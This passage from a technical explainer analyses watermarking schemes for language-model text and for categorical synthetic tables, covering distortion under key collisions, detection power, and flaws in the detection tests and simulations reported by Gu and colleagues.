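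Kuditipudi and colleagues call their watermark distortion-free because each answer, averaged over keys, has exactly the same distribution as an unwatermarked answer. Someone who asks one question and doesn't know the key cannot tell statistically that the answer is watermarked. The Gemini ratings support the practical side of this argument.

Cai and colleagues object that the name is misleading because the distribution is still distorted under a single key. In exponential and inverse transform sampling, the key and the preceding words determine the next word, so the average divergence under one key equals the entropy of the original choice, as in the earlier example with two words. For the three words above, that entropy is 1.03 nats.

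Cai and colleagues measured this distortion on web text from Llama-3-8B. They tested exponential sampling at three values of the parameter τ, and two versions of Unbiased Watermark. One version uses inverse transform sampling. The other puts the words in an order set by a key, discards the first half of the total probability and doubles the rest, so some ordinary randomness remains.

| Scheme | Detected at 1 in 10,000 | Detected at 1 in a million | KL per token |
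|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, τ = 0.5 | 38% | 16% | 0.71 |
| Exponential, τ = 1 | 90% | 82% | 1.03 |
| Exponential, τ = 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Unbiased, inverse transform | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Unbiased, half discarded | 100% | 100% | 1.1 |

By comparison, the adaptive green list detected every text at both false-positive rates with a divergence of 0.57 nats per token. But the values in the table are only a rough guide to each scheme's distortion. When a rule at most doubles each probability, its divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the 1.1 in the last row must include something besides the effect of the watermarking rule. The comparison also counts only distortion under one key. For a reader who sees one answer, the green list has no advantage, because it also distorts the average distribution.

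Cai and colleagues are right that no detectable watermark can be "distortion-free" without qualification. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) clarifies the term by separating three guarantees. A scheme is step-wise distortion-free if it preserves the average distribution of one token, weakly distortion-free if it preserves that of one whole answer, and strongly distortion-free if it preserves that of many answers together. The paper classes the schemes of Aaronson, Christ and colleagues, and Kuditipudi and colleagues as weakly but not strongly distortion-free.

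### What happens when keyed numbers repeat

A key collision occurs when the software uses the same keyed numbers twice. Within one answer, this can cause loops. Kuditipudi and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B for lists, such as 20 ideas for the title of a paper, and used exponential sampling with a hash of only the previous token. List items usually follow the same comma or line break, so the keyed numbers at the start of each item were the same, and the model kept repeating itself. Hashing the previous four tokens greatly reduced the repetition, but some text was still noticeably repetitive.

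A collision reduces variety across answers, because a repeated prompt often produces the same answer. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this by starting at a random point in their list, but the method can produce only as many different answers to a prompt as the list has entries. They recommend 256 entries as a practical length and found no noticeable effect on quality. Golowich and Moitra calculate that the number of requests before an answer repeats is typically about the square root of the list's length, which is 16 for 256 entries.

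Wu and colleagues proved that under collisions the average total variation distance for exponential and inverse transform sampling is 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the vocabulary. For the three-word example, the distance is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. The rule that discards half the probability gives a smaller distance, 0.43, because it often leaves more than one possible word.

To measure the effect, researchers generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the average score for each prompt with and without the watermark. On summaries, perplexity differed by 0.30 between two unmarked batches, 1.89 with exponential sampling, 1.78 with inverse transform sampling and 2.08 with a green list at δ = 2. On translations, the two sampling schemes changed the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 5.6 and 5.5 points, compared with 3.8 for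 the green list and 0.8 between unmarked batches. When one prompt is used repeatedly, schemes that preserve the average distribution can thus cause more distortion than a fairly strong green list.

### Remedies and what they cost

Using a different secret key for every answer is an obvious remedy, but the detector must then try all the keys. If M keys each have a false-positive rate of α, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − α)^M. With α = 1 in 10,000, trying 1,000 keys raises the combined rate to about 9.5%. To keep it low, the owner has to set a much stricter threshold for each key, which makes marked text harder to detect.

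Wu and colleagues instead weaken the key's control over each word. Their beta-watermark puts the words in a keyed order and gives the first half of the probability a total weight of β and the second half 1 − β. With β = 0, it discards the first half completely, and with β = 0.5 it leaves the distribution unchanged. Any β in between preserves the average over keys. These are the differences in perplexity on summaries and the detection rates on a separate text-generation task:

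| Setting | Perplexity difference | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-watermark, β = 0 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0.1 | 0.35 | 89% |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0.2 | 0.34 | 71% |
| Beta-watermark, β = 0.3 | 0.31 | 41% |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 0.55 | 77% |
| Green list, δ = 1.5 | 1.12 | 95% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2.08 | 99% |

Most of the benefit comes from leaving some ordinary randomness in the draw, which β = 0 already does. At β = 0, the detection rate matches that of the green list with δ = 1.5, and the perplexity difference is close to the 0.30 that chance alone produces. Raising β to 0.3 removes nearly all of the remaining difference but more than halves the detection rate, so a β above 0.1 is hard to justify.

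Hashing more preceding tokens also makes collisions rarer, but it makes the mark less robust to editing. With a window of four tokens, changing one word alters the keyed numbers for that word and the next four. Replacing every fifth word can therefore remove the whole mark.

SynthID-Text reduces repetition by leaving a token unmarked if the preceding four tokens have already occurred in the same answer. It can also store these four-token contexts from earlier answers, which extends the guarantee from one answer to several. Each unmarked token reduces the evidence available to the detector, and storing contexts from more answers takes more computation. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used the version that stores contexts only from the current answer.

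In the list method, a longer list gives more variety, but it slows detection and gives unmarked text more chances to match by luck. But when Kuditipudi and colleagues extended the list from 64 to 4,096 entries, exponential sampling needed only four to eight more tokens for about the same power. To keep several answers to different requests nearly independent, the list must be much longer than the length of an answer times the square of the number of answers. For ten answers of 100 tokens, that means well over 10,000 entries.

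*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* describes a variant that jumps at random to one of several nearby entries in the list after each word. With d possible jumps, the number of possible paths grows like d to the power of the text's length, instead of being fixed at the length of the list. A faster detection algorithm keeps the search manageable, but the detector searches many more paths for the best match, so unmarked text has more chances to match.

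### Scores for predictable text

None of these remedies helps when the model's output is highly predictable. To measure how much evidence a text can carry, Kuditipudi and colleagues averaged 1 − p over its words, where p is the probability the model gave each word. The average was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B, 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and only 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, which answers instructions more predictably. Only about a quarter of the Alpaca answers, with a median length of around 100 tokens, reached a p-value of 0.01. A green list with δ = 2 was noticeably easier to detect, largely because it pushed the model towards less predictable words.

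Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, found that such predictability is normal in three open-weight models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B) on financial questions and programming tasks. In more than 90% of next-token distributions, a single token had at least half the probability.

They therefore designed watermarks for this case. The key supplies a random value s at each step, and a fixed table gives every word a score for every s. The software then pairs words with values to maximize the average score while keeping each word's overall probability the same. This is an optimal transport problem, like planning deliveries from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost, and a standard method, Sinkhorn's algorithm, solves it quickly.

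SimplexWater uses scores of 0 and 1, taken from an error-correcting code. Here are three rows from a small version of the code:

| Word | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| grey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two words have different scores for two of the three values of s. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.9 and "grey" 0.1. The software gives "grey" a probability of 0.3 when s = 2, where "overcast" would score 0, and zero otherwise, so its average probability is still 0.1. The average score rises from 0.67 to 0.77. If two words had the same score for every s, choosing between them would leave no evidence, so Tsur and colleagues look for a table in which the scores of every pair differ for as many values of s as possible. They present the simplex code as the best choice among yes/no scores for the least favourable distributions.

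HeavyWater allows scores of any size and draws the table at random from a distribution with a heavy tail, meaning that very high values are fairly common. This helps because predictable text gives the software few chances to choose a different word, so each chance should yield as much evidence as possible. The researchers derived a formula for the average rise in the score when only two words are possible. Dividing that rise by the standard deviation of unmarked scores gives these values per token:

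| Scores | Likelier word at 0.9 | Likelier word at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, balanced | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Normal distribution | 0.25 | 0.038 |
| Gumbel distribution | 0.25 | 0.044 |
| Exponential distribution | 0.26 | 0.049 |

The number of tokens needed for detection falls with the square of these values. When the likelier word has a probability of 0.99, detection takes about a sixth as many tokens with exponentially distributed scores as with yes/no scores, but at 0.9 the choice of scores matters much less. The row for the Gumbel distribution also describes Aaronson's scheme, which Tsur and colleagues proved is a special case of their design when s can take very many values. For HeavyWater they chose a lognormal distribution, which gave the best detection in practice.

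In tests of two new schemes, HeavyWater and SimplexWater, HeavyWater gave the strongest detection of the schemes that preserve the average distribution, including exponential sampling, inverse transform sampling and SynthID-Text with 15 rounds. SimplexWater gave a better trade-off than the green list at every level of distortion. On programming tasks with Llama2-7B, replacing a green list of δ = 2 with either new scheme, while keeping the same hash, improved the average −log₁₀(p-value) by up to 250% and reduced distortion. Multiplying the probabilities of high-scoring words by 1 + δ and those of low-scoring words by 1 − δ strengthens the mark in both schemes, but the average distribution is then no longer preserved exactly. Here δ is between 0 and 1.

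The p-values for HeavyWater rely on a normal approximation, which the researchers found very accurate for texts of 300 tokens. An owner who needs a false-positive rate of one in a million should still check the approximation on unmarked text, because when scores have a heavy tail, a few high ones can inflate the total by chance. The theory also assumes a fresh random value at every step, but a hash of earlier words gives the same value when a phrase repeats, so both schemes remain vulnerable to key collisions.

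## Marking categorical columns by changing how they depend on each other

Designers of text watermarks try to avoid repeating keyed numbers, but the scheme Gu and colleagues proposed for categorical tables repeats them on purpose. All rows with the same values in one set of columns get the same keyed number for the other columns, so the watermark becomes part of the relationship between the two sets. Shuffling the rows doesn't change that relationship, and deleting rows at random only makes it harder to measure.

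In the first example, the owner of the bank table hashed the customer number, which works only while each number stays with its row. A buyer who trains a new generator on the table gets new rows, and Gu and colleagues argue that no generator can be expected to reproduce a link between an arbitrary ID and the other columns. A link between ordinary columns is more likely to survive because generators are designed to reproduce such links.

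### Inserting the mark

The owner first splits the columns into two sets, X and Y. The X columns keep their values, and some rows get new Y values:

1. The owner lists every combination of Y values in the original table and numbers them from 0 to K − 1.
2. For each row of the synthetic table, the software decides at random, with probability p_w, whether to overwrite it.
3. If so, it hashes the row's X values with the secret key to get a number from 0 to K − 1.
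4. It replaces the row's Y values with the combination that has this number, written h(x).

K is the number of combinations, so two Y columns with four values each can give K = 16. The random choice in step 2 is independent of the key and the data, so even a buyer who knows the algorithm can't work out which rows the owner overwrote. Buyers can't find those rows by comparing their copies either, because the owner generates a new table for each buyer before marking it.

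Suppose the bank now records three levels of insurance (none, basic and full), and the owner marks that column. X consists of two columns, mortgage and age group, whose four combinations are equally common. With p_w = 0.1 and one particular key, the probabilities of none, basic and full cover change as follows:

| Group | Unmarked | Keyed value | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage, under 40 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | none | 0.19, 0.27, 0.54 |
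| Mortgage, 40 or over | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | basic | 0.09, 0.19, 0.72 |
| No mortgage, under 40 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | full | 0.63, 0.18, 0.19 |
| No mortgage, 40 or over | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | none | 0.55, 0.18, 0.27 |

In each group, every probability shrinks by a tenth, and the keyed value then gains 0.1.

### The bound and the exact distortion

Gu and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the marked and unmarked distributions is at most p_w. Marking changes a row with probability at most p_w, and it can alter the probability of an event only through the rows it changes. No event's probability can therefore change by more than p_w, and total variation distance is the largest such change.

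The paper's proof adds up the probability that flows into and out of each combination. It defines these flows as conditional probabilities, whose sum can be much larger than p_w. The argument works if the flows are defined as joint probabilities instead, so the bound is correct.

It is also easy to replace the bound with an exact value. Within a group x, every category except h(x) loses a share p_w of its probability, and h(x) gains what the others lose, which is p_w(1 − P(Y = h(x) | X = x)). Averaging over the groups gives

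TV = p_w (1 − P(Y = h(X))).

Here P(Y = h(X)) is the share of unmarked rows that already have their keyed value. In the example it is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.20, so the distance is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The formula also gives the share of rows that change. All the changed rows in a group move to the same category, so no changes cancel out, unlike in the example with hashed customer numbers.

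A different key gives a different distance. If the key happened to assign each group its most common level of cover, the distance would be 0.035, and if it assigned each group its rarest level, 0.0875. Over all keys, h(x) is equally likely to be any of the K categories, so an unmarked row already has its keyed value with probability 1/K on average, however uneven the column is. The average distance is therefore

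p_w (1 − 1/K),

or 0.067 in the example. With many categories this approaches p_w, and the simple bound is then almost exact.

### Which links weaken

Marking leaves the link between mortgage and age unchanged, because both columns are in X, but it weakens the links between the insurance column and the X columns. Before marking, 70% of mortgage holders and 20% of other customers had full cover. Those figures are now 63% and 23%, so the gap has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40. The gap in full cover between older and younger customers has fallen from 0.20 to 0.13, a loss of about a third, even though the owner overwrote only a tenth of the rows.

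After marking, every such gap is 0.9 times the original gap plus 0.1 times the gap in the keyed values. Under this key, "full" is the keyed value for half of the customers without a mortgage and for none of those with one, so the second term subtracts 0.05. A key that assigned "full" to both groups with a mortgage and "none" to the other two would instead widen the gap from 0.50 to 0.55. Averaged over keys, the second term is zero and each gap shrinks by exactly a tenth, but a buyer has a table marked with only one key. Some keys could make a relationship that doesn't exist in the unmarked data appear as a difference of up to ten percentage points. The risk is greatest when X has only a few groups, since the keyed values of many small groups tend to average out.

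Links among the Y columns can weaken too, because the key picks a whole combination of Y values without regard to how common it is, but it can pick only combinations that occur in the original table. *Post Randomisation for Statistical Disclosure Control* (Gouweleeuw, Kooiman and colleagues, 1998) describes a similar problem for a statistical agency that randomly changes entries to protect privacy. If the agency changes gender and number of pregnancies separately, the table may contain pregnant men. The paper's solution is to treat such columns as one compound column. In a watermarked table, the owner can avoid these impossible rows by putting both columns in Y or both in X. A table with many restrictions of this kind may have no split that respects them all.

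Numeric columns are safer to edit, since a small change to a salary rarely makes the row absurd. *TableMark* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) singles out changes to categorical cells as a threat to row integrity. Its scheme therefore changes how many rows of each kind the generator produces and never edits a finished row. It groups similar rows into clusters, uses the key to pair the clusters, and encodes each bit of a message by which cluster in a pair is larger.

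### Drawing replacements from the column's own distribution

Uniform replacement is particularly harmful to an uneven column. Suppose Y has four categories with probabilities 0.077, 0.077, 0.077 and 0.769. On average, only a quarter of the replacements will be the most common category, so with p_w = 0.1 its share falls from 0.769 to about 0.72.

Gu and colleagues offer a variant that they call pseudorandom mapping. It picks the replacement by inverse transform sampling, using a keyed number computed from x and the overall probabilities of Y's categories. An unmarked row then already has its keyed value with probability Σp² on average, where the sum runs over the categories of Y, so the average distance is

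p_w (1 − Σp²).

For these four categories, Σp² is about 0.61, and the average distance falls from 0.075 to 0.039. The paper's first simulation uses the ordinary version, and its Y consists of two independent columns of this kind. With their 16 combinations, the variant would reduce the average distance from 0.094 to 0.063. For the insurance column, whose overall shares are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, it would reduce the distance only from 0.067 to 0.064. Where the variant changes fewer rows, it also leaves less evidence for the detector.

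The paper says that the variant leaves the marginal distribution of Y unchanged. This is true on average over keys but usually false for a single key. If the owner of the first bank table hashes the mortgage column, half of all keys assign the same insurance value to customers with and without a mortgage. With those keys, the overwritten tenth of the table is all "yes" or all "no", and the share of insured customers becomes 55% or 45% instead of 50%.

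More groups make the error smaller. For a category with probability p, the standard deviation of its marked share over keys is

p_w √( p(1 − p) Σ P(x)² ),

where the sum runs over the groups x. Even the 36 groups in the paper's first simulation leave a noticeable error, because one of them contains 28% of the rows. With p_w = 0.1, the share of the common category in each Y column would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. That is still much better than the average loss of five points under uniform replacement, so the variant is worth using for uneven columns, as long as the owner checks the marginals under the chosen key before selling the table.

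Even on average over keys, the variant preserves only the marginals. The links between X and Y still weaken by a fraction p_w, because the replacements ignore how Y depends on X. A result proved in *On Invariant Post Randomization for Statistical Disclosure Control* (Nayak and Adeshiyan, 2014) suggests a remedy. The joint distribution stays the same if an agency keeps X fixed and randomises Y separately within each category of X, without changing Y's distribution there.

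A watermark could follow this rule by using the keyed number to draw from the distribution of Y within the row's group. The joint distribution, averaged over keys, would then be unchanged, and the watermark would never create a combination that was impossible before. A single key would still distort the distribution, by 0.049 on average in the insurance example. The owner would also need a reliable estimate of Y's distribution in every group, which is hard to get when groups are small.

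### Undoing the replacement

To test a suspicious table, the owner tries to reverse the watermark's insertion and checks whether this recovers the original distribution. The algebra for this reversal is older than watermarking. In the method that Gouweleeuw and colleagues developed at Statistics Netherlands, the agency publishes the probabilities with which it changed each category, and analysts use them to estimate the true frequencies without bias. In a watermarked table the probabilities depend on the key, so only the key's holder can estimate the original frequencies this way.

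Let P′(y | x) be the share of rows in group x of the suspicious table that have the value y. The recovered probability is

- P′(y | x) / (1 − p_w) if y is not the keyed value h(x);
- (P′(y | x) − p_w) / (1 − p_w) if y is the keyed value.

For mortgage holders under 40, the marked probabilities of 0.19, 0.27 and 0.54 convert back to (0.19 − 0.10) / 0.9 = 0.10, 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.30 and 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.60.

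The full test has these steps:

1. The owner lists all combinations in the original table and adds every pair of an X group with its keyed value, since marking may have created new combinations.
2. The owner applies the formulas above to the suspicious table and multiplies by the size of each group to get a recovered joint distribution.
3. The owner computes the total variation distance between the recovered and the original distribution.
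4. The software draws many random distributions over the same combinations, applies the same formulas to each, and computes their distances from the original.
5. The p-value is the share of random distributions that are at least as close to the original as the suspicious table is.

The printed pseudocode omits the recovered distributions from the distances, but the paper's text and results include them, so implementations of the test should follow the text.

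The random distributions come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Gu and colleagues mostly set its parameter to 0.1 for every combination. With such a small value, each draw puts most of the probability on a few random combinations.

In three simulations with marked tables, with p_w from 0.05 to 0.3, none of the 500 random distributions came as close to the original as the recovered one. The paper reports these results as p-values of 0.

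### Which tables the test can reject

The test's null hypothesis is that the suspicious table's distribution was drawn from the Dirichlet prior, and the alternative is that the table carries the mark. But a dispute will almost always involve another possibility, such as real data about similar customers, a rival's synthetic table, or an unmarked table from the owner's own generator. All of these resemble the original far more closely than a random draw from the prior does.

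The paper's false-positive simulation doesn't cover such cases. Gu and colleagues built 1,000 random distributions in each of two ways. In the first, they drew a whole number from 1 to 16 for each combination and divided by the total. In the second, they turned such numbers into probabilities with the exponential formula that language models use. At a significance level of 1%, the detector flagged these shares:

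| p_w | Random numbers divided by their total | Exponential formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The false-positive rates are close to 1%, so the detector seldom mistakes one kind of random distribution for a marked table. But an owner would only accuse a competitor over a table that resembled the owner's data. The paper acknowledges that no single prior suits all data and advises owners to test the false-positive rate before selling anything. It also suggests a prior spread evenly over all possible distributions, but this wouldn't solve the problem, since hardly any draws from it would look like the owner's data.

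The paper's own formulas show what happens to an unmarked table from the same generator. Reversing an insertion that never took place raises every probability except that of the keyed value, which falls. The distance from the original is then

p_w (1 − P(Y = h(X))) / (1 − p_w),

which averages p_w(1 − 1/K) / (1 − p_w) over keys. For p_w = 0.05 and K = 4 this is 0.05 × 0.75 / 0.95, or about 0.04.

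A distance of 0.04 is tiny compared with that of a typical Dirichlet draw. In the paper's first simulation, for example, one combination makes up 16% of the table. Fewer than one in 10,000 Dirichlet draws give this combination a probability of 10% or more, so almost no draw comes within 0.06 of the original. With p_w = 0.05 and 16 combinations of Y values, an unmarked table would be at a distance of about 0.05 before sampling error, and the detector would also flag it with a p-value of 0.

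The weaker the mark, the closer the unmarked table comes to the original. With p_w = 0 there is no watermark, but the test would still report one in any large table from the generator.

Tracing a copy to a particular buyer has the same problem. Suppose the owner tests buyer A's key on a table that carries buyer B's mark. The distance is p_w / (1 − p_w) times the share of rows whose keyed values differ between the two keys. Its average is also p_w(1 − 1/K) / (1 − p_w), so the test would identify A, and every other buyer on the list, as the source of B's copy.

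### The regenerated table

Gu and colleagues also simulated a buyer who trains a new generator on the marked table. They drew 5,000 rows from an artificial distribution with three X columns and two yes/no Y columns (K = 4) and marked them with p_w = 0.05. They then trained TabSyn, a published generator for synthetic tables, on the marked rows and produced 4,500 new rows. The new table's distance from the marked one was 0.069. After the reversal, its distance from the original was 0.056, and the p-value was 0.

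The reported 0.056 isn't enough to tell whether the watermark survived, though the researchers conclude that it did. An unmarked table would lie at about 0.04 even with unlimited rows, and sampling error in 4,500 rows would raise that to a little over 0.05, so 0.056 is about what one would expect from a table that never had a watermark. But TabSyn's own errors could also have pushed a marked table that far from the original.

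Counting the rows in the regenerated table that broke a rule of the artificial data would probably have been far more informative than the distance. In that data, the second Y column could take its higher value only when the first X column was at its maximum. Half of all keyed values are the higher one, whatever the row's X columns contain, so with a typical key the mark would break this rule in about 1.7% of the rows. If TabSyn had reproduced these violations faithfully, around 75 of the 4,500 rows would have contained one. This count could have been compared with the count in a table from a TabSyn model trained on unmarked data.

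Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* to test whether language models pick up a watermark from their training data. For each model trained on marked documents, they trained a "clean twin" on the unmarked versions and ran the same detector on both.

In *RaMark*, Che, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared 50 marked tables with 50 unmarked ones from the same generator. They then simulated a thief who trained a new generator on each marked table and released its output instead. They measured detection by the probability that a marked table scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After retraining, this probability was at most 0.60 for seven earlier table watermarks and between 0.79 and 1.00 for their own, which builds a wave-like relationship into numeric columns.

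Che and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues' scheme as work on making watermarks survive retraining in categorical data, but leave it out of their comparison. Whether its mark survives retraining is an open question. The mark lies in the joint distribution, which a good generator should learn, but it moves that distribution by only about 0.04 at p_w = 0.05, less than the difference of 0.069 between TabSyn's output and its training table.

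### A proper control

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that the null hypothesis of a watermark test must be that the data are independent of the key. The hypothesis covers real data, a rival's table and the owner's unmarked output.

To test whether a table is marked, the owner can reverse the insertion with the true key and with 999 random ones, then rank the 1,000 resulting distances from the original distribution, smallest first. In a marked table, the true key should bring the distribution closer to the original than almost any random key. If the table is independent of the key, the true key is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-value is its rank divided by 1,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use this method because they found that standard formulas for p-values can fail when the model, the documents and the key interact. *Dataset Watermarking with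 Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a test on generated text. The guarantee holds for any data source that doesn't depend on the key. Ranking the keys of all buyers in the same way would also identify the right buyer.

This guarantee is an average over possible keys, but an owner uses only one. Dao and colleagues give the example of a test that never flags unmarked text with 90% of keys and flags 10% of it with the rest. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but an owner with one of the bad keys gets a rate of 10%. When they ran existing text and image watermarks with 1,000 keys each, the false-positive rate exceeded 40% in the worst cases, despite an advertised rate of 1%.

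Tables can be even worse, because large unmarked tables from one generator all have nearly the same distribution. In the insurance example, one of the 81 possible keys assigns every group its most common level of cover. For an unmarked table, this key produces a distance of 0.039, the smallest of all 81. It would therefore rank first in practically every large unmarked table, and its false-positive rate would be close to 100%, whatever the average over keys.

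The owner can deal with this by calibrating the test for the key in use. That means generating, say, 999 unmarked tables with as many rows as the suspicious one, reversing the insertion in each with the true key, and recording the distances. The p-value is then

(1 + number of unmarked tables at least as close to the original) / 1,000.

Even the unlucky key passes this check if the table is large enough, because a marked table should give a value near 0 and the unmarked ones values near 0.039. If the owner suspects that the buyer trained a new generator, the owner should put the unmarked tables through the same kind of retraining.

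Calibration is reliable only if the suspicious table resembles the calibration tables in every respect except the mark. Dao and colleagues found that a SynthID detector calibrated on one kind of text exceeded its advertised false-positive rate on Python code with every key they tried. An owner who calibrates on synthetic bank customers could likewise misjudge a rival's table of customers from a different region.

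For such cases, Dao and colleagues suggest still comparing keys but requiring a much smaller p-value. Suppose the owner wants a false-positive rate of at most 0.5% for the key in use and accepts a 0.5% chance of having drawn a key with a higher rate. The p-value threshold is then 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000. If more than 0.5% of keys had a false-positive rate above 0.5%, the average rate over all keys would exceed this threshold, which the ranking rules out.

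Ranking keys can give a p-value of 1 in 40,000 only if at least 40,000 keys assign different values. With K categories and G groups, there are only K^G different assignments, and the insurance example has 3⁴ = 81. Its p-value therefore cannot fall below about 1.2%, however many rows the table has. Adding three more yes/no columns to X would raise the number of groups to 32 and remove this limit, but each group would then have only an eighth as many rows for estimating its probabilities.

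## Detecting a watermark when a table has many categories

Gu and colleagues' detector for categorical tables recovers the joint distribution of a suspicious table and measures its distance from the original. This requires the owner to estimate the probability of every combination of categories, and each additional column multiplies the number of combinations. Ten yes/no columns allow 1,024 different rows, and adding a four-category column raises that to 4,096. The number of different rows that can occur is the support size, k. A large k makes this detector less reliable but does not harm a detector that only counts matches with the key.

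### Why the estimate gets worse

The natural estimate of a category's probability is its share of the rows. Suppose a table has n rows and k equally common categories. Each category has about n/k rows, give or take √(n/k), so its estimated probability is typically off by √(n/k) / n. The total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions is half the sum of these k errors, which is proportional to √(k/n), with a constant of about 0.4.

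With 10,000 rows, the error is about 0.13 for 1,024 categories and 0.26 for 4,096. A watermark with a replacement rate of 0.05 shifts the distribution by at most 0.05, so both errors are much larger than the shift. After adding the four-category column, the owner would need 40,000 rows to bring the error back to 0.13.

The error is smaller when a few categories hold most of the rows. It is then roughly the sum of √p over all categories, divided by √(2πn), where p is a category's probability. Gu and colleagues' first simulation allows 576 combinations, but one makes up 16% of the table, and the error is the same as for about 185 equally common categories. The number of possible categories is therefore only a rough guide to the error. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) replaces it with a measure of how the probability is spread, because no bound can hold for every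 distribution when there are infinitely many categories.

The error can be large, but it is predictable. *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) quotes a bound that holds for any distribution over k categories. With n rows, the probability that the error exceeds √(k/4n) by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). For 1,024 categories and 10,000 rows, the error exceeds 0.18 in at most about one table in 3,000.

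### What the simulations measured

Gu and colleagues tested their detector on artificial tables that, according to the paper, had 10,000 rows. The second simulation differs from the first only by one extra column with six categories. These are the distances between the recovered distribution and the original:

| Replacement rate p_w | First simulation (559 categories) | Second simulation (2,322 to 2,343 categories) |
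|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0047 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.0067 | 0.014 |
| 0.15 | 0.0073 | 0.017 |
| 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.027 |

At p_w = 0.05, the number of categories that occurred rose by a factor of 4.2 and the distance by a factor of 2.1, which agrees well with the square-root rule. But every p-value in both simulations was 0, so the detector found every watermark. Gu and colleagues showed that the error rises with the number of categories and inferred that detection could eventually become less reliable.

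The reported distances are surprisingly small. With 10,000 rows, sampling error alone would put an independently drawn table about 0.05 from the true distribution in the first simulation and about 0.11 in the second, more than ten times the distances reported at p_w = 0.05.

The reported distances grew by factors of 3.0 and 2.7 between p_w = 0.05 and 0.30, probably because the experiments compared each marked table with the same table before marking. The printed algorithm does this, although the text says that the owner keeps only the original data and the list of secrets. Two tables made from the same rows share the same sampling error, which cancels out. The only remaining error comes from the random choice of rows to overwrite, and it grows like √(p_w / (1 − p_w)), or by a factor of 2.9 over this range. If the reference table had been independent, the distances would have grown by only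 about a quarter.

The stated number of rows, 10,000, is also doubtful. The paper's probabilities would produce only about 400 and 1,250 categories in that many rows. The category counts and the distances both fit tables of about 100,000 rows. This would also explain why a third simulation, with only 122 to 125 categories, had larger distances (0.0081 to 0.022) than the first. Even with 100,000 rows, an independent table in the first simulation would be about 0.017 from the true distribution.

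An owner who has kept only the original data should expect much larger distances than the paper reports. In the first simulation, with 10,000 rows and p_w = 0.05, the sampling error is about as large as the shift the watermark causes.

### Testing without estimating every category

A table can have too few rows to estimate its distribution well but enough to show that the distribution has changed. With k categories, estimating an unknown distribution to within a total variation distance of ε takes k/ε² rows, up to a constant factor (Canonne, 2024, *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*). Testing whether the distribution equals a known one or is at least ε away from it takes only about √k/ε² rows.

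The second result began with uniform distributions, in which all categories are equally common. For these, Paninski proved in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* that this number of rows is sufficient and necessary. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) credits Valiant and Valiant with a test that works for any known distribution, adapts to that distribution, and needs no more rows than this.

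For ε = 0.05, the formulas give these numbers of rows for two category counts from the simulations:

| Task | k = 559 | k = 2,336 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the distribution | 224,000 | 934,000 |
| Testing it against a known one | 9,500 | 19,300 |

Counting coincidences, or pairs of rows in the same category, shows how the test can work with so few rows. In a table with 10,000 rows and 559 categories that should be equally common, there are about 50 million pairs of rows. Each pair coincides with probability 1/559, so the expected number of coincidences is about 89,400, with a standard deviation of about 300. If the true distribution is at a distance of 0.05 from uniform, the expected number is at least 1% higher, or about 900 more, which is three standard deviations. The test can therefore detect this distance even though estimating each category's probability from the same rows gives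 a larger total error, about 0.09.

The distance used by Gu and colleagues could do nearly as well with a better threshold. Canonne shows that the distance between a sample and a known uniform distribution also gives a test with about √k/ε² rows, if the analyst compares it with the value expected from sampling error alone. In the same example, the expected distance is 0.094 if the distribution is uniform and at least about 0.103 if it is 0.05 away from uniform, while chance moves the distance by only about 0.003. *Differentially Private Testing of Identity and Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2017) gives the gap between the two expected distances as proportional to ε²√(n/k) when n is between k and k/ε². The detector could use this gap if it were calibrated on unmarked tables of the same size, as recommended in the previous section.

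Constant factors matter in practice. Canonne's proof that the distance test errs at most a third of the time requires more than 200√k/ε² rows, far more than the example suggests are needed.

The reference must also be exact. If the owner has only a sample from the original distribution, the test needs k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) + √k/ε² rows, according to Canonne. For ε = 0.05 this is about 13,000 rows with 559 categories and 29,000 with 2,336, which is still manageable. A more serious problem is that a table from a retrained generator never matches the original exactly, even after the owner reverses the watermark. Canonne notes that tolerant testing, which accepts small differences and rejects larger ones, typically needs many more rows.

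### Counting matches with the key

All these tests check for any change in the distribution, but the owner knows which change the watermark made. The owner can compute each row's keyed value from the X columns and count matches, as in the first bank table. The owner then has to estimate only one number, the share of matches, so k doesn't affect the error.

Let K be the number of combinations in the marked columns alone, and suppose that an unmarked row matches with probability 1/K. The watermark raises this to

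1/K + p_w (1 − 1/K).

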